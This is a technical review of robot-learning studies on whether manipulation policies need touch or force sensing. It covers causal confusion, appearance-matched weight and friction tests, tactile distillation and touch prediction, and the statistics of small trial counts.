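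Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* that a single reading, height, can make a policy fail. They trained π0 to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 centimetres. When they adjusted the height reading for the difference in table height, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials at both new heights. It had learned to associate absolute height with the next step of the task. On a table of fixed height, absolute height also predicts contact perfectly.

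Without joint readings, π0 succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on the lower table and 17 of 30 on the higher one. With wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 29 of 30 on the higher table. These policies commanded movements relative to the gripper's current position, so the same image could correspond to the same movement at any height.

### Causal confusion

These failures are examples of an older problem in imitation learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard can predict braking well from the light alone. On the road, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it has no signal to start braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to respond to pedestrians,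 and it drives better despite having less information.

The light and the next action are correlated because both depend on what the driver did a moment ago. An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand, would show that the light doesn't cause the braking, because the driver would not respond. De Haan and colleagues therefore train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

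Testing a policy on unused demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because the misleading correlation holds there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but had about twice as many collisions on average (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread).

In manipulation, a closed gripper can mislead a policy as the brake light does. The demonstrator closes the gripper because the object is in place, and the policy treats the closed gripper as evidence that the object is there. MolmoBot's response to a still arm may be a similar case. Surface texture or background can mislead a policy in the same way.

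A policy is especially likely to rely on its own past commands in place of force, because they correlate with the next command. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy that can infer its previous action learns to repeat it. Suppose a demonstration has 500 time steps and the command changes at only five of them. A policy that always repeats the last command is right 99% of the time but never begins a new movement.

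Policies that use the gap need past commands to sense resistance, but they can also learn to copy those commands. Xu and colleagues found that long histories encouraged policies to continue past trends instead of responding to the images. They used short histories for slow contact tasks and a longer one of nine steps for sorting by weight, where the history had to cover the whole lift. They also recorded demonstrations in which someone moved the target and the operator had to recover. This reduced the problem but did not remove it.

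Researchers disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributes the problem to covariate shift instead, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either name, since each known case has needed its own remedy or new expert advice that takes a lot of effort to collect.

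### Where the physical cues stop working

A policy can use the gap and the gripper's opening in place of force because mechanics relates them to force, but the relation holds only within a narrow range of conditions. It can change with the arm's pose, as the example of the extended arm showed, or with the controller. If someone doubles the controller's stiffness, the 8.8-millimetre gap that used to correspond to 15 newtons corresponds to 30, enough to push the microwave away. A policy that only imitates the operator's commands is also affected, because the same commands now produce twice the force.

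A payload changes the gap even without contact. A 500-gram tool weighs 4.9 newtons, which lowers the extended arm by 15 millimetres unless the controller compensates. When the arm presses downwards, the tool's weight adds to the force but not to the gap. A policy that presses until the gap reaches its usual value for 15 newtons will therefore apply about 20 newtons.

Fast movement can also create a gap between leader and follower that looks like the effect of force. If the follower responds 50 milliseconds late and the operator moves the leader at 0.2 metres per second, the follower trails by 10 millimetres even when it touches nothing. In slow contact with the arm drawn in, the same vertical gap would correspond to 17 newtons. A policy trained on one operator's slow movements could therefore treat a faster movement as resistance. Operators also differ in how far they push the leader past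 a surface, and a policy that imitates their commands reproduces the resulting force.

How far the gripper closes depends on the object. The fingers close almost completely on a sheet of card, so a rule like that of Yang and colleagues might reopen the gripper and drop the card. The rule also can't distinguish the intended object from anything else that stops the fingers, such as the edge of a box.

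## What happens when weight, friction or stiffness changes but the appearance does not?

In an appearance-matched test, a policy handles objects that look the same but differ in weight, friction or stiffness. Colour and shape don't reveal the difference, so the policy must detect it from what happens on contact or manage without knowing it. One such test used the vented and locked bottles, and another used the 50-gram and 350-gram objects on the conveyor belt.

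A policy's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a policy could score while ignoring the hidden quantity. If the task is to sort light and heavy objects onto two plates, a policy that always chooses the same plate is right half the time. If the task is only to lift the objects, one grip force may work for both, as 5 newtons did for the full and the empty can. A lifting test can therefore show that a policy ignores weight only if no single grip works for every object.

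### The same can, empty or full of marbles

In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick up a can and set it down at a fixed spot. The can was empty in half of the trials and held marbles in the other half. The team tested six touch sensors, one at a time, and recorded 60 demonstrations with each, 30 of them with the marbles inside.

They used each set of demonstrations to train two policies with ACT, the method that ALOHA uses. One policy received the joint positions, the gripper's opening, the touch readings and images from two cameras. The other received the same inputs except the touch readings. The touch sensor stayed on the fingers for both policies, so they gripped the can with the same material. The table shows successes out of ten attempts.

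| Sensor on the fingers | Light can, no touch | Heavy can, no touch | Light can, touch | Heavy can, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-sensing resistor | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| FlexiTac (pressure array) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| eGain (liquid metal in silicone) | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Contact microphone | 7 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Daimon (camera behind a soft membrane) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| eFlesh (magnets in a soft block) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

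Across all six sensors, the policies without touch succeeded in 83 of 120 trials and those with touch in 94. If touch made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that touch helped.

Friction probably explains why some policies did well without touch. The force-sensing resistor and FlexiTac have slippery surfaces, while the other four sensors have softer ones that grip better. Holding a full can of drink takes at least 5.7 newtons per finger if the friction coefficient is 0.3, but only 1.7 if it is 1.0. With the Daimon sensor on the fingers, the policy without touch succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which suggests that the same grip held both cans.

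The gripper widths the policies commanded are more informative than the success rates. Policies without touch tended to command one average width for both cans, just as a network predicts an average mass for cups that look alike. Policies with touch learned separate widths for the light and heavy cans.

With the force-sensing resistor, the two policies scored 4 and 3 out of ten but failed in different ways. The policy without touch typically failed to lift the heavy can completely. The policy with touch typically lifted it but dropped it halfway to the target because the can slid on the slippery surface.

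Neither policy could react quickly to a slip, since each carried out 1.6 seconds of movement before its next observation. The marbles may also have changed more than the can's weight. A contact microphone might pick up their rattling, which would identify the heavy can without measuring its weight.

### Sorting by weight, hardness and roughness

Sorting tests avoid the problem of a single grip that works for everything, because the robot has to act differently for each kind of object. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenViTac*, designed 11 simulated tasks and built eight of them on a real robot as well. Five tasks depend on a property that is meant to be hard to see:

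- placing a block on one of two plates, depending on whether it is light or heavy;
- doing the same with soft and hard blocks;
- doing the same with smooth and rough blocks;
- keeping a block if it is rough, and otherwise picking up another;
- finding the empty can among cans that look similar.

The other six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug or picking up a potato chip, require careful contact but no judgement about which of two properties an object has.

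Wu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, usually on 100 demonstrations. They compared 11 models, nine of which had no touch input. These nine were six VLAs and three world-action models, which build on networks that predict how a scene will change. The table shows success rates in simulation over 100 trials per task.

| Model | Touch | Weight | Hardness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
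| π0.5 | No | 53 | 60 | 64 |
| StarVLA (Qwen3) | No | 44 | 38 | 42 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | No | 53 | 76 | 65 |
| XVLA | No | 28 | 30 | 56 |
| Lingbot-VLA-2 | No | 52 | 58 | 58 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics | No | 52 | 46 | 54 |
| FastWAM | No | 49 | 84 | 67 |
| Lingbot-VA | No | 50 | 44 | 39 |
| StarVLA (Cosmos) | No | 51 | 67 | 94 |
| FTP-1 | Yes | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVTLA | Yes | 89 | 99 | 100 |

The nine models without touch showed no sign of detecting weight. Seven scored between 49% and 53%, which is what guessing would produce. The other two scored lower, probably because they sometimes failed to put the block on either plate.

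The hardness and roughness tasks are not fully appearance-matched, so a high score on them does not require touch. FastWAM reached 84% on hardness and StarVLA (Cosmos) 94% on roughness, so the simulated images must contain some evidence about both properties. A soft block may visibly dent when the fingers close, which would be a physical cue, while a rough block may just look rough.

The best comparison is between π0.5 and OpenVTLA, because OpenVTLA is π0.5 with touch added, trained with the same settings. Touch raised the score from 53% to 89% on weight, from 60% to 99% on hardness and from 64% to 100% on roughness. But touch did not guarantee a high score, since FTP-1 also had it and reached only 61% on weight.

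OpenVTLA's performance also depended on how touch changed over time. When Wu and colleagues replaced its recent touch readings with copies of the current one, its average score on the five property tasks fell from 90% to 79%, with some of the largest drops on the weight and hardness tasks.

On the real robot, the four VLAs tested each scored exactly 10 out of 20 both on roughness and on finding the empty can. A policy that guesses at random gets exactly 10 of 20 right only 18% of the time, so the chance of eight such scores would be about one in a million. A simpler explanation is that each policy always made the same choice. The test conditions were balanced, so this would give exactly ten successes if the robot carried out every movement correctly. FastWAM scored 8 and 9 on the two tasks. The two models with touch scored 18 and 19 on roughness, and 14 and 17 on the cans.

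### A general-purpose model that watches for slip

A capable enough vision system can find evidence that the designers of a touch test unknowingly left in the images. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by letting it control a simulated robot without further training. The tests use OpenViTac and UniVTAC, the latter an older set of eight simulated touch tasks.

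For each task, the model received segments from one to three successful demonstrations. Each segment showed a short series of movements and the scene before and after them. At every decision, the model also received the current images, the robot's state and a record of its earlier actions and their results. It then chose the next few movements of the arm and gripper. In half of the tests, it also received images from touch sensors in the fingers.

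Without touch, the model succeeded in 76.3% of UniVTAC trials and 80.6% of OpenViTac trials, averaged over the tasks. The best specialist policies, which used touch, had published averages of 70.9% and 68.7%. Yang and colleagues relaxed the success criterion for the potato chip task, but without that task the model's OpenViTac average is 78.7%, against 68.7% for the best specialist.

Some of the perfect scores came from visible texture. The model succeeded in all ten trials of each of three tasks: sorting blocks by roughness, choosing the rough block, and classifying cylinders in UniVTAC. In enlarged images, Yang and colleagues found ridges and surface patterns that people can easily overlook, and these features also appeared in the model's notes on its own actions. A policy can therefore solve these tasks by looking closely at the objects.

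Cameras may also explain why touch raised the average by 17.5 percentage points on UniVTAC but only 1.2 on OpenViTac. Six of the eight UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed camera, while every OpenViTac task also has a wrist camera.

Weight was harder for the model, which sorted light and heavy blocks correctly in five of ten trials without touch, the score expected from guessing. But in at least three of the successes, it tested the weight by loosening its grip on the block and watching whether it slipped, then put the block on the correct plate.

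This works because a loose grip can hold a light block but not a heavy one. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.5 and the model loosens the grip to 1 newton per finger. The two fingers can then hold at most 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 newton, the weight of about 100 grams, so a 50-gram block stays in place and a 300-gram block slides. The model obtains this physical cue, the slip, by acting. The method fails if the heavy block is much rougher than the light one.

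Yang and colleagues based this account on the model's notes and the visible movements. The notes may not fully reflect what determined the model's choice, but a block sliding after the gripper opens slightly is good evidence of its weight either way.

With touch, the model sorted the blocks correctly in only four of ten trials. In the three pairs of trials that Yang and colleagues examined, it detected only faint sideways stretching in the touch images, or a pattern like the one from the light block in the demonstrations, and classified the heavy block as light. How much the sensor's surface stretches also depends on where the fingers hold the block, how wide they are open and how the arm is moving. Adding touch seems to have made the model rely less on a test that worked.

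### What ten trials can settle

The difference between five and four successes is a single trial, so it can't show that touch made the model worse at judging weight. Even the score of five says little by itself. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for the true success rate, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For five successes in ten trials, this gives 24% to 76%. The model might be worse than a coin at sorting by weight, or it might be right three times out of four. With 50 successes in 100 trials the interval is 40% to 60%, which is why the OpenViTac scores near 50% are better evidence of guessing.

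The model faced the same ten scenes with and without touch, so comparing the results scene by scene gives slightly more information than the totals alone. It succeeded five times without touch and four times with it. At least three scenes succeeded only without touch, so at least two must have succeeded only with it. A split of three to two is no evidence either way. Reliably distinguishing true success rates of 50% and 40% would take nearly 400 separate trials with touch and as many without.

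Other results from ten trials vary in reliability. Without touch, the model sorted soft and hard blocks correctly in seven of ten trials, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. A score of ten out of ten on roughness would happen by chance only about once in a thousand attempts, so that result is solid despite the small sample.

### Could poor control or too little data explain the failures?

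A robot can fail a contact task because it lacks information about force, moves clumsily, can't see the target or has had too little training. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give examples of each in *Seeing Touch from Motion*. They tested policies 15 times on each of four tasks: putting a fragile tube in a rack, inserting a light bulb, erasing a whiteboard and sharpening a pencil. The table shows how many trials succeeded.

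| Policy | Tube | Light bulb | Whiteboard | Pencil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, no touch | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Diffusion Policy, no touch | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| ACT with touch images | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| ViTacMotor, with touch | 11 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

Xu and colleagues attribute incomplete erasing to the lack of force information, which is plausible because every policy without touch picked up the eraser. In the tube task, the arm and gripper blocked the fixed camera's view of the rack, so a better-placed camera might solve that problem without touch. Adding touch images to ACT raised the total only from 22 to 28 successes in 60 trials, which could be chance. ViTacMotor did better, but it also processes its inputs differently, so not all of its advantage comes from touch.

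More data can also improve policies that have no sense of touch. After training on 100 real demonstrations, π0.5 inserted a USB plug in 3 of 20 trials on OpenViTac's real robot. With 500 simulated demonstrations added, it succeeded in 8 of 20, as many as OpenVTLA did with the same additional data. Its low initial score was therefore partly due to too little training data. On *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of everyday contact tasks, adding touch did not meaningfully improve the policies.

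Some experiments make these explanations much less likely. The simplest train both policies on the same demonstrations and remove only the touch input from one, as Zorin and colleagues did. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) also keeps the low-level controller the same. This controller lets the arm yield to forces and still receives force readings when the policy doesn't, so removing touch from the policy doesn't make the arm less gentle. But training both policies on the same data doesn't show that the one without touch had enough. With more demonstrations, it might have learned to use a cue in the images.

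A sorting task can distinguish choosing the wrong plate from moving the block badly. If the real-robot VLAs always chose the same plate, they must have carried out the movement correctly whenever that plate was the right one. Clumsy movement would have caused failures with both kinds of block. Researchers could show this directly in future tests by reporting which plate the robot chose in each trial and whether it put the block down properly.

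Testing one policy with several weights has a similar advantage, because success with a light object shows that the policy can find, grasp and carry it. *VTLA-RL*, from a different group (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulation with random variation in mass and friction, so the policies had practised with different weights and did not depend on demonstrations alone. For tests on a real robot, the researchers hid weights inside a drink can and a milk carton, and covered the robot's fingers with a film to make slipping more likely. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per weight level.

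| Policy | Light (100–150 g) | Heavy (500–550 g) | Heaviest (650–700 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no touch | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning, touch | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Demonstrations only, touch | 65% | 65% | 35% |

The policy without touch handled the lightest objects well, almost matching the policy with touch, but it fell far behind at the two heavier levels. Its failures there weren't due to a general lack of skill. Some of its decline must come from heavy objects being harder to carry, since the policy with touch also declined. In training, the can weighed at most 250 grams and the carton at most 600, so the heaviest level was new to both policies.

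The gripper's controller uses measured force to apply whatever grip the policy requests. If it also did so for the policy without touch, the two policies differed only in the information they had when choosing the grip. The third row shows that skill matters too, because with light objects the policy with touch but no reinforcement learning did worse than the one with reinforcement learning but no touch.

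Measuring grip force can reveal a difference between two policies even when both succeed every time. *GIFT* (2026) trained one policy for a robot hand with an estimate of fingertip force and one without. Both held the object in all 25 trials, but the policy without the estimate gripped more than twice as hard as necessary, with a median force of 2.55 newtons compared with 1.20 for the other. Trials with a fragile object, such as a strawberry or a paper cup, might have exposed the difference in the success rates.

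In *ViTacPhys*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on six pairs of objects that looked similar but differed in measured mass, stiffness or friction. They counted a grasp of a soft object as clean only if the hand didn't visibly crush it. One policy received estimates of the three properties from a separate network that used images and touch. In 36 trials, this policy made 14 more clean grasps than an ACT policy. The estimates arrived after contact, when the objects had begun to behave differently. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three trials per object and one person judged the damage by eye.

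### Changing the appearance and keeping the physics

The reverse test keeps an object's weight, friction and stiffness the same and changes how the scene looks. A policy that relies on physical cues should apply the same force as before.

Most such tests record only whether the robot succeeds. In *FabricBench* (2026), a set of simulated cloth-handling tasks, a policy called Fast-WAM flattened silk in 64% of trials when the appearance was familiar and in none when it changed. In T-shirt flattening, changing the appearance lowered policies' success rates by 2 to 50 percentage points, while starting with a more crumpled shirt lowered them by 58 to 78. A policy that can't recognise a cloth may also fail to find its edges, so these drops don't show that any policy misjudged a force.

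Changing the lights has a similar effect. On OpenViTac's real robot, π0.5 assembled gears in 7 of 20 trials under normal lighting and 2 of 20 under altered lighting. OpenVTLA succeeded in 10 of 20 under each, presumably because touch readings don't depend on lighting. With the additional simulated demonstrations, π0.5's successes fell only from 10 to 8, so more varied training images can also provide some protection against lighting changes.

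*ForceBand* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a network to estimate people's finger forces from the electrical activity of their muscles, recorded by a wristband. A robot policy then learned from 15 demonstrations per object to pick up household items such as mustard bottles, squeeze them and put them down. The policy predicted both the movement and the grip force, and its peak forces ranged from 3.2 to 19.3 newtons depending on the object.

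He and colleagues then tested the policy with new backgrounds, extreme lighting, distracting objects and items it had not seen before. The robot still picked up, squeezed and put down the objects in the right order, but changes in background and texture altered how hard it squeezed. They would have missed this if they had recorded only whether the robot completed the three steps. They don't give the size of the effect, so it may have been too small to matter in practice.

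This policy also receives the measured grip force as an input, so it is not vision-only. However, the sensor measures only how hard the gripper is squeezing, not how hard it should squeeze. In this system, the images help determine that target, so adding a force sensor doesn't remove the influence of appearance.

Some of that influence is reasonable, because an object's appearance can help predict its mass and friction. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 described an object from five images taken before contact, and a network used only this description to sort the object into one of three mass classes and one of three friction classes. On objects that were not in its training data, the network was right 54% of the time for mass and 74% for friction. A glossy surface is often slippery, so a policy may have good reason to grip a glossy bottle differently from a matt one, but not to grip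 harder because the tablecloth has changed.

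## Does touch during training help a policy that later works by sight?

Touch sensors wear out and need calibration, so several research groups use them only during training. The deployed policy then has to choose its actions from images, instructions and joint readings. If training with touch makes it succeed more often, those inputs contained useful information that ordinary imitation had not extracted. This conclusion requires a control for extra training and network size, because increasing either can also improve a policy.

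### Predicting touch from images

One approach is to predict what a touch sensor would register and give the prediction to the policy as an extra input. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, call their version TacImag. It has five steps:

1. A robot records demonstrations with cameras and a GelSight sensor, which films a soft gel from behind as objects press into it.
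2. The researchers add random noise ε to each touch reading. A network receives the noisy reading x_k, the images I and the joint readings s, and learns to estimate the noise. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_k, k, I, s)‖², where ε̂ is the network's estimate and k indicates how much noise there is.
3. They freeze this network. Starting from pure noise, it can now generate a touch reading that fits the current images by removing the noise in ten steps.
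4. A policy learns the task from the images, the joint readings and the generated touch.
5. For the tests, a dummy finger of the same shape replaces the sensor.

Generated force fields, which are grids of forces across the fingertip, raised a real robot's successes from 4 to 13 out of 15 for screwing in a bulb, from 3 to 9 for wiping a whiteboard and from 1 to 6 for inserting a belt. In simulation, they raised the average success rate over six tasks only from 53.6% to 57.5%. Even with a real sensor, the average was 58.2%, so touch had little to add on those tasks.

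When the robot had to sort golf balls from ping-pong balls, generated touch images raised successes from 5 to 11 out of 15 with a wrist camera, which could see the dimples, but only from 4 to 5 with a camera in front of the robot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TacImag turns faint visual cues into a form that the policy can use more easily, and adds nothing that the camera images lack. The generated touch can't contain more information about the ball than the camera images and joint readings do, because TacImag computes it from only those and random noise.

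A predictor can also work on tasks that have no touch recordings. In *FELT*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2.6 million pairs of images and touch readings from an existing collection. The predictor estimates the probability and strength of contact at every cell of a pressure pad on each finger. Its loss is the sum of the errors in the two estimates. The policy receives the predictor's internal activations.

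Across four new tasks with 40 trials each, the policy that used the touch predictor's activations succeeded in 103 of 160 trials, compared with 72 for a policy without them and 101 for one with a real touch sensor. Li and colleagues also tested a policy that used activations from DINOv2, the image network they had built the predictor on. It succeeded in only 70 trials, so extra visual features alone don't explain the gain. The comparison is imperfect because training adjusted part of the touch predictor to each task, while DINOv2 stayed frozen.

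In *FD-VLA*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compress the prediction into a single token, a list of numbers that the network processes like a word. One part of the network computes a token p from the images and the robot's state, and another encodes the measured force as a token f. Training minimises L = L_action + λ‖p − f‖², where L_action is the usual imitation loss and λ sets the weight of the force term.

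The policy with the predicted token succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials, while a version that received the measured force through the same module succeeded in 51.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raw force readings are too noisy to use well, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six if neither policy were better. The researchers didn't test the module with λ set to zero, so the added processing of images and joint readings may account for some of the improvement over the original model, which succeeded in 23.3% of trials. They also don't report how accurately the token predicts force.

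### Copying a teacher that has touch

A student policy without touch can also learn directly from a teacher policy that has it, a method called distillation. Blind walking robots learned in a similar way from teachers that received a simulator's hidden values. In the published code for *HapticVLA* (Gubernatorov, Sannikov and colleagues, 2026), the student learns to reproduce the average of the demonstrated action and the teacher's action.

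TacitTouch also copies how the teacher computes its actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in November in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. The teacher, from *SimpleTouch* (2026), is π0.5 with an added module for touch, and the student is π0.5 without that module. Both start from random numbers and turn them into the next 50 actions in ten steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which specifies how to change the numbers. Training works as follows:

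1. The teacher learns the task from 50 demonstrations with touch and is then frozen.
2. For a moment from a demonstration, the student starts from random numbers and carries out between zero and nine of its ten steps.
3. Teacher and student both receive the half-finished actions, the images, the instruction and the joint readings. Only the teacher also receives the touch reading.
4. Both compute the next velocity, and training moves the student's velocity and activations towards the teacher's.
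5. The student also learns from the demonstrated actions in the usual way.

The total loss is L = L_velocity + 0.01·L_features + L_demo. Its terms are:

- L_velocity = ‖v_S − v_T‖², the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's velocities;
- L_features, the squared difference between their activations, averaged over the 18 layers that generate actions;
- L_demo = ‖v_S − (ε − A)‖², where A is the demonstrated actions and ε is the noise mixed into them.

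Here too, if the same images can go with different touch readings, the student can at best learn the teacher's average response to them.

In simulation, TacitTouch raised the average success rate over four tasks from 61.5% to 77.5%, close to the teacher's 79.5%. On a real robot, it raised the average over four other tasks from 50.0% to 72.5%, while the teacher reached 76.25%. TacImag averaged 73.8% in simulation and 55.0% on the robot. This version of TacImag generated touch images, which had made wiping worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A version that generated force fields might have done better.

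### How much of the gain came from touch?

To find out, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained another student the same way, but with a teacher that had no touch. The table shows success rates in simulation, with 100 trials planned per task. The students in the second and third rows learned only from their teachers, without L_demo.

| Training of the policy without touch | Lift bottle | Lift can | Put bottle | Insert tube | Average |
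|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 92 | 59 | 31 | 64 | 61.5 |
| Teacher without touch | 95 | 63 | 38 | 68 | 66.0 |
| Teacher with touch | 95 | 72 | 38 | 93 | 74.5 |
| Teacher with touch, and demonstrations | 96 | 85 | 37 | 92 | 77.5 |

Distillation alone therefore added 4.5 percentage points, and giving the teacher touch added another 8.5. Nearly three quarters of those 8.5 points came from inserting the tube, and the rest came from lifting the can, where the difference between 63% and 72% could be chance. The teacher's touch made no difference to the student on the two bottle tasks.

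The tube result is good evidence that the images contained information that ordinary training had missed. That information is unlikely to have come from the joint readings, because the simulated joints jump straight to their commanded positions, so their readings show almost nothing about resistance.

Even the policy trained only on demonstrations may have benefited from touch indirectly. These tasks come from *UniVTAC* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scripted gripper that slows down when the simulated sensor registers contact and stops at a set depth. A policy that imitates such a script copies movements that depended on touch.

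Copying the teacher's activations mattered more than copying its actions. Without L_features, the loss term for copying activations, average success fell from 77.5% to 65.0%, and success at inserting the tube fell from 92% to 55%. The HapticVLA method, which copies only actions, averaged 65.5%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a touchless teacher on the real robot, so it is unknown how much of the 22.5-point gain there came from touch. The student moved a fragile chip intact in all 20 trials, compared with 11 for the policy without a teacher and 18 for the teacher. Since the student did at least as well as its teacher, touch may not be the only reason for its success.

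### Dimmed images and moved cameras

Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested the policies after halving the brightness of the camera images. In simulation only, they tested them after turning the fixed camera by up to 30 degrees around the workspace and the wrist camera by up to 15 degrees. The table shows average success rates.

| Policy | Simulation | Simulation, dimmed | Simulation, cameras moved | Robot | Robot, dimmed |
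|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no touch | 61.5 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 38.75 |
| TacImag | 73.8 | 64.5 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 46.25 |
| TacitTouch | 77.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 72.5 | 66.25 |
| Teacher, with touch | 79.5 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 76.25 | 73.75 |

TacitTouch kept its advantage over ordinary π0.5 when the images were dimmed by halving every pixel value. TacImag lost more in simulation, plausibly because errors in its generated touch carry over into its actions. This dimming is a mild test, however, because it doesn't move shadows or reflections.

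Moving the cameras cut TacitTouch's advantage over ordinary π0.5 from 16 points to 8.5. On the tube task, which had shown the clearest benefit from touch, the advantage disappeared as TacitTouch's success rate fell from 92% to 58% and ordinary π0.5's from 64% to 58%. The teacher still succeeded in 99% of trials. The student could no longer use the visual cues it had learned in place of touch when it saw the task from the new viewpoints. Some of the moved cameras had a blocked view, which no training could have fixed.

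### Tasks where the student learned nothing from touch

On four further simulated tasks, TacitTouch gained almost nothing:

- **Inserting a rod into a hole:** the teacher succeeded in 85% of trials, but the student and ordinary π0.5 both succeeded in 25%.
- **Classifying cylinders by their surface (Grasp Classify):** the teacher reached 99%, the student 51% and ordinary π0.5 48%.
- **Pulling out a key:** the teacher reached 62%, the student 42% and ordinary π0.5 36%.
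- **Inserting an HDMI plug:** all three stayed at 3% or 4%, so the student had no advantage to copy.

Yang, Wang and colleagues say they can't tell from these results whether the images lacked information or the training failed. The camera setups suggest that the images lacked information. All four tasks had only a fixed camera, as did the two bottle tasks, where a teacher with touch helped the student no more than a teacher without it. The tube and can tasks also had a wrist camera. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the camera in the ball-sorting task.

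Grasp Classify is an exception, because GPT-6 Astra solved it without touch in ten of ten trials by noticing the cylinders' texture. Yang, Shi and colleagues used the same benchmark and the same single fixed camera, so their camera images must contain enough information to classify the cylinders. Their student scored 51%, which is what it would get if it handled every cylinder correctly but guessed the class.

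However, the student may not have received that information. In the main simulated tasks, TacitTouch shrinks each image from 640 × 360 pixels to 224 × 126. If it does the same in Grasp Classify, a ridge 3 pixels wide becomes about 1 pixel wide and may disappear. Astra also had two example demonstrations and a record of earlier steps, while the student saw only the current image, in which the fingers may already have covered the texture. The student could therefore have failed because of the image size, its lack of memory or the training itself, even if the camera captured the texture.

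The evidence for the rod task is weaker. Astra succeeded without touch in six of ten trials (60%), compared with 25% for the student. But Astra could try one direction, see the rod stop and then try another, which takes memory.

### Touch sensors against wrist cameras

If a wrist camera shows much of what a touch sensor measures, adding touch should help less when the policy already has a wrist camera. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, tested this in November with 1,000 trials on a real robot. They trained ACT policies on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and varied only the inputs. Every policy also had a scene camera and a first-person camera. The table shows successes out of 60 for the three tasks tested with all four combinations of wrist camera and touch.

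| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Touch without a wrist camera did better than a wrist camera without touch on all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard. In the bag task, adding touch led to 36 more successes when there was no wrist camera but only 13 more when there was one, and the other two tasks followed the same pattern. Wrist images and touch therefore seem to provide some of the same information. In two tasks, using both was slightly worse than using touch without a wrist camera, though these differences may be due to chance.

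In the wiping task, touch was most useful for picking up the eraser. After picking it up, policies wiped successfully in 28 of 31 trials with the wrist camera and 43 of 48 with touch, but only 13 of 23 with neither. The wrist camera may have shown the gripper's flexible fingers bending against the board, though the study didn't test this.

Touch still helped policies that had a wrist camera. Either the wrist images lacked some of the information that touch provides, or 200 demonstrations were too few for the policy to learn to extract it. Using a teacher with touch to train a student that has a wrist camera but no touch could help decide between these explanations. If the student performed as well as the policies with touch, the information must have been in its images and joint readings.

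### Does the student represent force?

Yang, Wang and colleagues aim to train a student to "behave as if you could feel touch". A student can do this without representing force. Suppose the teacher slows down whenever the tube touches the rim of the hole. If contact always happens at the same height in the 50 demonstrations, the student can match the teacher's actions and activations by recognising that height, much as π0 relied on height in the pen task.

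They did not probe the student for force, but they show attention maps, which indicate the parts of an image that most influence the action layers. In the chip task, the student's attention was concentrated on the fingers next to the chip. That area would contain evidence of force, but a policy would also use it to determine the chip's position.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the total contact intensity on each finger from FELT's activations, before adjusting those activations to any task. The errors were 31% to 82% larger than with encoded readings from the real sensor, which has an obvious advantage at predicting its own readings. When the probes predicted where the gripper would move next, the errors were 7% to 16% smaller with FELT's activations than with the sensor's readings. Policies using FELT and policies using the real sensor succeeded about equally often, so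 FELT's benefit may come more from anticipating movement than from estimating force. Li and colleagues don't report the probes' errors for plain DINOv2 activations, so it is unclear how much training on touch contributed to either ability.

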